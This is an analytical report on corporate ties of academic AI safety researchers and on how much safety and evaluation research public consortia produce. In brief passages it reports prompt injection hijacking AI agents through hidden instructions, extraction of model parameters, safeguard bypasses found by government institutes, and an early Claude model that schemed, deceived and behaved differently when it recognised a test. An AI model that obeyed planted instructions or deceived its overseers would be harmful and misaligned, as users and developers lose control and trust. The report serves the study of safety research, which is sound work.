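Professors used to consult for companies about one day a week and during the summer. According to *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* (2019), which drew on accounts from American universities, many appointments had come to split a professor's time evenly between company and university, or to leave only one day a week for the university, sometimes with no end date. Some professors who still gave a company only one day a week had signed employee contracts with non-disclosure and non-compete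 terms. The evidence is anecdotal, so it is unclear how common these contracts were.

The non-disclosure terms are the most serious problem for safety research. A professor who learns at the company that its model behaves differently when it recognises a test can't publish this through the university. The professor may also have to avoid the whole subject, because the company could claim that a later university paper used confidential knowledge.

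Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of the Vector Institute, worked part-time for Google for about a decade. He resigned in 2023 and said he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google. He also praised the company's conduct, so his earlier restraint seems to have been his own choice, not Google's order.

Some researchers in Europe hold similar posts. Cordelia Schmid, who works on computer vision, has combined a position at Inria with one at Google since 2018. Bernhard Schölkopf, a director at the Max Planck Institute that helps run the Tübingen AI Center, took a part-time role at Amazon in 2017, when the company announced a laboratory in the city. Neither mainly tests commercial models, so their posts do little harm to safety research. The risk would be greater if Inria asked Schmid to help INESIA examine Google's Gemini. German professors usually need their university's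 permission for paid outside work, but universities don't normally publish these permissions.

### Who sponsors Vector, Mila and the NSF institutes

Vector Institute's *Who we work with* names nine founding platinum sponsors. Google and Nvidia are two of them, and the others are four banks, the grocer Loblaw, Shopify and Thomson Reuters. In June 2022, 24 sponsors extended their support to 2027, for a total of about $40 million, according to Vector Institute's *Ontario strengthens its AI Ecosystem leadership position* (2022). The average is easy to work out:

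- Per company: $40 million ÷ 24 = about $1.67 million
- Per company per year: $1.67 million ÷ 5 = about $333,000

An average sponsor gives the Vector Institute roughly what three Canada CIFAR AI Chairs receive in a year. Losing one would hurt Vector, but it could keep operating. Platinum sponsors presumably pay more, but Vector doesn't publish what each one gives.

Most of these companies buy AI and would benefit if Vector found a fault in a developer's model. A bank, for example, would want to know if a chatbot leaks customer data. Google and Nvidia are in a different position. According to Vector Institute's *VECTOR SPONSORSHIP FROM NVIDIA RENEWED THROUGH 2027* (2021), Nvidia's agreement runs through 2027, so Vector will soon have to negotiate again. The Royal Bank of Canada has already renewed through 2032, according to RBC's *Royal Bank of Canada extends Vector Institute sponsorship*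 (2026).

Mila lists more than 100 industrial partners, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Cohere, as well as a mining company, the Bank of Canada and LawZero. It does not say how much, if anything, each partner pays, and a partner's role may be limited to a project or a training course. Still, Mila's partners make several of the leading models that its safety researchers might want to test.

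Mila's published rules of conduct require partners to disclose conflicts of interest beforehand, "even appearances of such conflict", and forbid them from recruiting Mila's people aggressively. Partners must also make research papers free to read within 12 months of publication, but they could keep an unwelcome result unpublished without breaking this rule. The rules don't require anyone to make the disclosures public. Vector doesn't explain on its sponsor page how it handles research about a sponsor.

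In the United States, Amazon, Google, Intel and Accenture helped pay for the NSF institutes chosen in 2021, and Capital One and Intel did the same in 2025. NSF requires universities with more than 50 employees to have a written conflict-of-interest policy. Researchers report their financial interests to their university, which decides what to do about them. Readers of these institutes' papers usually see only what the researchers put in the acknowledgements.

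### Students, jobs and free credits

*Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) quotes a figure that about 70% of new doctoral graduates go straight into industry. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) cites a study that found a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry. Many of the students who do the daily work in a public consortium can therefore expect a company to interview them.

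Students' hopes of working for AI developers could increase the amount of safety research while moving it towards subjects that developers like. A student who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason to study alignment, because Anthropic hires people who do. The student has less reason to study how often chatbots mislead patients, and perhaps even less to write a paper that makes Anthropic look careless.

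Researchers also move from companies to publicly funded institutes. Hugo Larochelle led Google's AI research in Montreal before joining Mila as scientific director. He told The Logic that he left partly because Google had become more resistant to publishing research and working with universities. A researcher with this background knows how a developer works but may not want to embarrass former colleagues.

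The evidence about free credits is better. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) examined 104,226 scientific papers from 2018 to 2025 that cite AI models. It used language models to read the funding acknowledgements and to sort papers by whether they only mentioned a model, used it or built on it. Among papers in the same field and year, those that acknowledged company credits were 3.8 percentage points less likely to use open-weight models. About 82% of papers with no identified funding used open-weight models.

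The gap arises partly because people with credits choose larger models, which are more often closed, and adjusting for size halved it. When Trišović and Sivaloganathan looked only at the 61,689 papers with complete country data, the gap shrank to 1.1 points, which could be chance. Only 940 papers acknowledged credits. The result is therefore weak, but it is consistent with the fact that researchers can spend credits only on the vendor's platform. Researchers with time on a shared computer or donated hardware used open-weight models slightly more.

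Safety testers have good reason to use closed models, because somebody has to test the models that the public uses. But a group that can afford to test only one company's models has nothing to compare its results with. If it finds that OpenAI's model fails 8% of the time and has no money to test Claude or Gemini, readers can't tell whether that rate is good or bad.

### What the studies of influence show

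The best-known early study, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), examined the funding of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 whose funding it could determine, 77 (52%) had at some point received money from a large technology company. Also counting student funding and past jobs raised the share to 84%. Among professors who had written about AI ethics, 19 of 33 (58%) had received direct funding.

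The last figure reflects a difference of about two people, since about 17 of the 33 ethics researchers would have had company money if they had been funded at the same rate as everyone else. The study covered four rich universities and could not determine the funding of another 118 professors. It found that company money was common but did not show that the money changed anyone's conclusions, and Abdalla and Abdalla did not claim to have proved intent.

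Later studies are much larger. Gnewuch and Ruas found that companies funded 10% of papers at ten leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2022, while public and non-profit funders supported 51%. The company share peaked at 11% in 2020 and then fell to 9%. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, looked at authors' affiliations instead of funding. They found that 28% of 58,687 papers on language technology had at least one author affiliated with a company. In 2024, the share was more than a third.

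Trišović and Sivaloganathan, however, found that the share of computer science papers with a company author fell from 19.2% in 2018–2022 to 9.1% in 2023–2025. They looked at all papers that cite an AI model, a group that grew greatly after ChatGPT, while Bosten and Kleinberg looked at the conferences where companies like to publish. Both findings can be right, since companies may write a smaller share of all AI papers but a larger share of the prominent ones.

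In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared safety research at five companies and six American universities. They used a language model to pick out 1,178 safety and reliability papers from January 2020 to March 2025. The universities published about twice as many of these papers as the companies, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for theirs than any of the universities. Safety made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'.

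The companies mostly wrote about alignment and testing models before release, and wrote little about harm to people who use the products. Universities published 53 papers on misinformation and companies published eight, adjusted for each institution's share of the authors. A set of high-risk subjects that included misinformation, medicine, finance and persuasion made up 6% of university papers and 4% of company papers. Universities neglected these subjects almost as much as companies did, so company employment can't be the main reason for the neglect.

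Strauss and colleagues' comparison also lacks a group without company ties. Stanford, MIT and Berkeley are among their six universities, and Abdalla and Abdalla found company money in all three. If ties to developers influence professors, the university papers contain some of that influence. Strauss and colleagues also counted papers on each subject by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, which would miss a paper on deceptive chatbots that used other words.

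The closest evidence that ties to companies are associated with different choices of subject comes from social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. About half had an author with a recent tie to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. Such ties were especially common in research on why people share false news, which directs attention to users, and rare in research on how platforms work, which directs attention to the product. But the companies may have funded people who already studied users, which would change the balance of the field without changing what any individual researcher chose to study.

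None of these studies compares what researchers with and without company ties conclude about the same product, so nobody knows yet whether those ties make safety evaluations more lenient. Medicine and nutrition have such comparisons. Bosten and Kleinberg cite one in which nutrition studies funded entirely by industry were about seven times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion as studies without industry money. Someone could do the same for AI by collecting tests of one model on one benchmark from both groups of researchers.

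### Would researchers without ties do better work?

The strongest argument for company ties is that researchers without them may not know enough. Developers have the logs of how people use their products, the engineers who trained the models and a good idea of which failures matter. A professor who has never seen a modern training run may spend two years on a problem that developers have already solved. Abdalla and Abdalla, harsh critics of company money, concede that critical work is nearly impossible unless companies grant access to their systems.

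An earlier analysis, summarised in *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), found that joint papers by companies and universities were more likely than others to produce new and important knowledge. Trišović and Sivaloganathan found that papers with a company author were 2.7 percentage points more likely to build on a model instead of just using it, after accounting for funding and computing. They suspect that company researchers bring practical skill that funding can't provide. The effect was concentrated in computer science, and companies may choose to join projects that were already promising.

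The need for access and technical knowledge is a good reason for only some ties to companies. Someone who studies a model's internal states needs access to them and may need a company engineer to explain what they mean. They don't need the company to pay for a doctoral student, sponsor the building or approve the paper. Strauss and colleagues found little joint authorship between universities and the companies they studied, which suggests that universities may be accepting money without getting much of the knowledge that is supposed to justify it.

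### Four remedies and how they have fared

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but it often fails when nobody checks. The journals in Bak-Coleman and colleagues' study require authors to declare recent competing interests. The researchers searched public records and found that 42% of the 227 articles with no declared interests had an author with a tie. Their definition of a tie is broad, and some authors may not have thought that writing a paper with a Microsoft employee counted. Editors with recent ties also handled about a third of the papers for which the journals named an academic editor, and the published articles disclosed none of those ties.

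The main association for language technology research does not require authors to declare conflicts of interest, according to Bosten and Kleinberg, who propose adding a box to the submission form. A box would be a start, but a longer statement is more useful. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), written under the conflict-of-interest rules of the think tank RAND, three contributors disclose that they work for Irregular, a company that tests AI models. The disclosure also identifies the recommendations that could expand Irregular's market, so readers can treat those with caution and still trust the rest.

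Disclosure also has to come early enough for contributors to refuse to take part. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Epoch AI, which built the test, said its contract had prevented an earlier announcement.

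Funding pools are meant to separate donors from researchers, but the research council that American cigarette companies set up in 1954 failed to do so. It had distinguished scientists as advisers, and by 1986 it had spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. But Abdalla and Abdalla report that industry lawyers usually controlled the money and rejected proposals based on the premise that smoking was dangerous. Most of the funding went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, including good work on the basic science of cancer. The AI equivalent would be a fund that supported excellent theoretical work but no tests of its donors' products.

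NSF ran a better pool with Amazon, a $20 million programme on fairness in AI that began in 2019. Amazon paid part of the cost, and NSF chose the winners through its usual peer review. The programme still wasn't blind, because every applicant knew Amazon was a donor. The Alignment Project falls between the two, as a government institute runs it but funders can score applications under its rules. Some experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) would prefer companies and researchers to work through a non-profit, which could also arrange for universities to study company data under independent ethics review.

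A research body can ban outside work most easily when it employs its researchers directly. In 2005 the US National Institutes of Health banned its staff scientists from paid consulting for drug companies. A government AI institute could impose the same rule on its testers. This would be harder for a university consortium, because its professors have other employers and a small country may have only a handful of people who understand frontier models. A narrower rule would let professors keep their company positions but bar them from testing the company's models or reviewing grants that concern it.

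Private evaluators need a similar rule. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that Scale AI, which sells training data, rated models from OpenAI and Cohere while both were its customers. It suggests that evaluators publish their financial interests and separate their sales and testing staff, as banks must do with some divisions. Outsiders would find it hard to verify that separation.

In 2020, Meta and outside academics studied how Facebook and Instagram affected the US election. The academics took no pay from Meta and had the final say over their papers. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who observed the project at its request, trusted the findings but wrote that the researchers had "independence by permission". Meta's staff handled the raw data, and the academics could ask only about things they knew the company could measure.

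University researchers rarely get terms even that good. Strauss and colleagues write that academic partnerships with AI companies typically require the company's approval to publish. A consortium could refuse such clauses on behalf of all its members, which would be easier than each professor negotiating with a company's lawyers. It would also need to negotiate access to the raw records, because otherwise its members could publish only what the company had chosen to show them.

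## How much safety and evaluation research the consortia produce

The funders of these consortia count papers, graduates and partners, but none seems to publish a total for safety research. Outsiders have to estimate it from members' papers, the projects funders choose, the tests other people adopt, and the findings that lead companies or regulators to make changes.

### What each measure misses

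The number of papers attributed to an organisation depends on how credit is assigned. Suppose a paper has one author from Mila, one from Google and two from Stanford. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, would credit all three organisations, because it counts an article once for every organisation with an author on it. Strauss and colleagues would give Google a quarter of the paper and Stanford half. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) labels a paper industry-affiliated only if a company published it or employs more than half of its authors, so this paper would not get that label.

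Consortia's papers are especially hard to count because members, such as a professor in the Munich Center for Machine Learning, may list only their university as their affiliation. Paper counts also miss unpublished evaluations, so they could greatly understate how much testing a country does. According to the Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026), US CAISI has assessed dozens of frontier models, some in classified settings. The National Security Agency also runs classified tests of models' hacking abilities and shares the findings "only as appropriate".

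The share of projects devoted to safety is easier to check, but it counts small and large projects equally, and a project's title reveals little about the daily work.

Adoption of a benchmark by other people is better evidence that the research was useful. Researchers at ETH Zurich built AgentDojo, which tests whether instructions hidden in a file or web page can hijack an AI agent. The American institute used it in January 2025 and wrote stronger attacks, which raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. Frontier developers' published results are a poorer guide to usefulness, because they rarely include responsible AI benchmarks, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

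A changed product or rule is the most direct evidence of influence, but the company usually decides whether to announce the change, and it may already have known about the fault.

### Safety's share of AI research

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* gives the broadest estimate. It reports that about 2% of AI research from 2018 to 2023, or some 45,000 articles, was about safety, and that safety research grew 312% over those years. ETO trained a model to recognise anything close to AI safety or security, and warns that the model sometimes includes articles that don't belong. The estimate excludes work published only in Chinese.

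*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a much narrower definition, counting research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A language model read the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences, and a second pass removed papers in which safety was only a side issue. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

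The newest figure comes from *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that covers the three leading machine learning conferences. The figure also relies on a language model and a definition centred on advanced AI.

| | All AI research | Ten conferences | Three machine learning conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of safety | Very broad | Narrow, excludes bias and ordinary reliability | Narrow, excludes bias and ordinary reliability |
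| Earlier share | Not given | 0.5% in 2020 | 0.3% in 2019 |
| Newest share | About 2%, with data to 2023 | 6.4% in 2025 | 8.3% in 2026, before one of the three had met |
| Main gap | Work published only in Chinese | Preprints, reports and workshops | Preprints, reports and workshops |

ETO uses the broadest definition but reports the lowest share, probably because its total includes AI papers from fields such as medicine and engineering, where few people work on safety. Work on safety has grown fastest at the conferences, so neither conference figure describes AI research as a whole.

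The share of papers counted as safety research depends as much on the definition as on the choice of conferences. Silva and Oduro put bias, privacy and similar subjects in a separate ethics class, which made up 6.0% of papers in 2025. Together, the 1,213 ethics papers and 1,282 safety papers made up 12.4% of the 20,160 papers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a study of 102,329 conference papers, has a larger safety class because it also includes work on robustness and on explaining models' decisions.

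Silva and Oduro checked their method by repeating it on samples of the papers with a second model. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper for closer reading. They agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was a main aim, but much of that agreement could be chance, because most papers passed. One researcher then judged 131 disagreements and sided with the original model in 96. Silva and Oduro argue that safety research ignores harm to Black people, and a narrow definition helps that argument. However, they state the definition and report separate measures that don't depend on it.

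Both conference counts used models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, so they could share the same mistakes. Their figures for individual subjects also differ. Silva and Oduro found 11 papers on testing for dangerous capabilities, while the forum post lists 55 from fewer conferences, although it also includes 2026. The overall trend is more reliable than the number for any one subject.

Researchers can do most of the published work without a developer's help. In Silva and Oduro's count, interpretability, attacks on models' safeguards and alignment training account for 72% of the 2,182 safety papers. Only 13 concern auditing and third-party evaluation, and fewer than 1% of the papers use evidence from deployed systems. UK AISI and METR publish much of their testing as reports, which counts of conference papers exclude.

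### Which countries and institutions publish most

ETO's *AI safety* counts articles by country for 2019 to 2024. American institutions contributed to 11,829, or 21% of the total, and Chinese institutions to 6,772, or 12%. The Chinese number grew by 365% over the period and the American number by 66%. ETO counts only articles with an English title or abstract, so China's real total must be higher.

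Dividing by population puts four countries with very different consortia close together:

- Canada: 1,486 ÷ 41 million people = 36 articles per million
- United Kingdom: 2,471 ÷ 69 million = 36
- United States: 11,829 ÷ 340 million = 35
- Germany: 2,588 ÷ 83.5 million = 31

Germany spends about five times as much per person on its university centres as the United States spends on its NSF institutes, but publishes slightly fewer safety articles per person. The German centres are a small part of German research, so national totals can't show how much they add.

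Eight of the ten organisations with the most articles are universities or public academies. Carnegie Mellon has the most with 646, ahead of Tsinghua with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. The Technical University of Munich has 340, more than Microsoft's 326. Carnegie Mellon leads an NSF institute and the Technical University of Munich belongs to the city's machine learning centre, but ETO credits articles to the universities whether or not the consortia paid for the work.

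Universities also publish most of the research on large models in general. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) attributes 4,851 papers to academic institutions and 1,425 to industrial ones. Universities' large share of safety papers therefore doesn't show that they are unusually interested in safety.

Mila is the only national institute near the top of any of these rankings. The forum post credited each safety paper to the organisation that led it, searching only for safety groups, programmes and funders on its own list. MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, had 48 papers, Mila had 46 and Google DeepMind had 42. The rule was looser for non-commercial organisations, so some papers that Mila members only co-wrote or mentored count as Mila's. When any affiliation counts, Google DeepMind has the most papers of any company, with 107, followed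 by OpenAI with 74.

Even with the looser rule, Mila led only about 2% of the 2,328 safety papers. That is still a good result for an institute with no target for safety research, and it suggests that a fair number of Mila's chairs have chosen to work on safety.

The organisations and funders on the forum post's list account for a shrinking share of the field. In 2026 they were linked to 150 (16%) of the 954 safety papers with full text available. Many authors on the other papers probably work at universities, some of them in consortia that the list leaves out.

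### A count of projects

The table gives another estimate, based on published lists of projects for the NSF institutes, Norway's AI centres and the task groups of NIST's consortium. A project is a clear case of safety or evaluation research if its name or stated main aim is about studying, testing for or preventing AI failures or harm caused by AI. It is borderline if it has another main aim but would probably include some of this work.

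| | NSF institutes, 2025 | Norwegian AI centres | NIST task groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects on the list | 22 | 6 | 6 |
| Clear cases | 1: TRAILS | 2: TRUST and SURE-AI | 5: testing, risk annotation, evaluation methods, bias and limitations, chemical and biological security |
| Borderline cases | 2: cyber defence agents, decisions that affect society | 1: AI for Decisions | 1: documentation cards |
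| Share for safety and evaluation | 5% to 14% | 33% to 50% | 83% to 100% |
| Main aim is frontier models | 0 | 0 | 0 to 2 |

The lists are complete, so the uncertainty comes from the classification. Changing one classification moves the American share by about five points and the Norwegian share by 17. Another reader might exclude TRAILS because it focuses on public participation, which would put the low end of the American range at zero. NIST's groups write methods and draft standards, so their high share reflects what members discuss more than how much research they do.

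The Norwegian share is higher partly because the research council set the themes. It doesn't mean that a third of Norway's money goes to safety, since some of TRUST's partners will probably do ordinary applied research. The count would also miss a team at an NSF institute for education that studied how tutoring software misleads pupils.

Canada is missing because CIFAR funds researchers, who can change their subject without changing a project title. Classifying Mila's programmes by name could therefore miss many of the 46 papers above.

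The firmest result, in the last row of the table, is that none of the 28 American and Norwegian research centres mainly aims to test or control the most capable models. Two of NIST's groups, on evaluation methods and on chemical and biological security, come closer.

### How 24 countries scored

The World Internet Conference's assessment of November 2026 graded countries instead of papers. A team led by Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge looked for public evidence of 130 specific facts, such as whether a country has a national safety institute or has funded safety research. They grouped the facts into 22 indicators and gave each country a grade from S, the highest, through A, B and C to D. They describe a country with an S or A as having "relatively stable arrangements". Three of the indicators bear on research:

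| Indicator | Countries with S or A | What a country needs for an A |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research and risk modelling | 11 of 24 | A national research body or programme; dedicated funding or an official risk framework; and an official research report since 2024 |
| Adversarial testing and auditing | Fewer than 40% | Published attack tests of specific models plus tests of whole systems or agents; or tests of systems, rules for assessment before release, and official guidance |
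| Controls on deployed systems | 5 of 24 | Rules for stopping a system, approval or risk-reduction requirements, and a case since 2024 in which an authority restricted one |

To get an S in safety research, a country needs a national body, funding, a framework and an official report. The grade does not depend on how much research the country does. A country whose universities publish thousands of papers gets a C if it has no national programme, framework or official report. The same country would get an A if it opened a small institute, gave it a budget and issued one report.

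Under the rule for testing, too, any domestic institution's results count, and the team's sources include developers' own system cards. A country with a large AI company could therefore earn an A even if none of its universities or public laboratories had tested a model.

The grades for deployed systems mainly measure enforcement, so a government with good safeguards and no dangerous product to withdraw can't get an A. The result of five out of 24 is therefore weak evidence about how much research anyone does on limiting AI systems.

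The team warns that "No" means only that it found no evidence in the sources it searched, which puts countries with less open government websites at a disadvantage. It did not calculate overall scores, and it chose countries partly based on how much public information was available. The 24 countries do not include Norway and Switzerland, whose public research is unusually relevant here.

Zeng's institute also graded its own country, China, and the Beijing institute's ForesightSafety Bench is the sort of public benchmark that helps a country on another indicator. The yes-or-no questions and published rules leave less room for favouritism than an expert's score would, and an outsider could repeat the search.

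The Paris Peace Forum gives a less favourable account of the rich democracies, writing that most G7 countries don't fund AI safety and security research themselves and rely on evidence that others produce and pay for. A country may earn an A for a single institute that is too small to supply its government with evidence. CeSIA, the French safety centre that co-led the Forum's work, would benefit from more funding for such research, but the Forum's view is consistent with the small share of American and Norwegian centres devoted to safety.

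### Findings that changed a product or a rule

The clearest academic success predates ChatGPT. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, showed that face analysis products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women up to about 35% of the time, and of lighter-skinned men less than 1% of the time. All three companies released new versions. Buolamwini and Deborah Raji tested these and found that errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, misjudged the sex of 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women.

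The comparison with Amazon and Kairos suggests that naming the companies made a difference, though Buolamwini was measuring the effect of her own work. It also suggests that the international network of government institutes gave up some of that effect by not saying which model got which safety score.

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer of the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues found that an algorithm widely used in American hospitals underestimated how ill Black patients were. This happened because it predicted the cost of care, and hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. The developer worked with the researchers on a version that reduced the bias by 84%, and New York's regulators wrote to the owner, UnitedHealth, about the original.

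University researchers have also led frontier developers to change their products. In 2024 researchers from Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and other universities recovered part of the hidden parameters of OpenAI models by sending ordinary paid queries. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. But Google employees led the work, so it is more a success for cooperation between companies and universities than for independent research. Qi and colleagues' retraining of GPT-3.5 may also have led developers to screen customers' training examples, but this is less certain because the companies had other reasons to do so.

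Government institutes have prompted product changes faster than the consortia have. In 2025, US CAISI found two security faults in ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could combine to take over a user's session, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and some led to fixes. Anthropic said it rebuilt part of its safeguards after the two institutes found ways around them.

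Private evaluators have had similar influence. Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and advised Anthropic not to release it, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published the advice and said it had largely fixed the underlying problem before release. Anthropic had also found related faults in its own tests, so it might have made the changes without Apollo's advice.

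Developers chose to publish all of these government and private cases, and they benefit from showing that such partnerships work. The public doesn't know how often a company received a warning and released the model unchanged. The academic studies of face analysis and hospital software are easier to judge because anyone can read both the original finding and the company's response.

Early access probably explains much of the difference in speed. CAISI, UK AISI and Apollo reported faults to engineers who expected to hear from them, and some of the models were not yet public. Academics testing released products had to find the right person at the company or wait for publicity to have an effect.

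No national consortium seems to have a well-documented case in which its own testing delayed or changed the release of a frontier model. The Norwegian centres and New York's testing network are too new to judge much by this, but Mila, Vector and the German centres have been operating for years.

Consortium researchers have had more visible influence on regulation. Yoshua Bengio, who founded Mila, chaired the group of independent experts that drafted the EU code of practice's measures for reducing technical risks, work that a count of Mila's papers would not include.
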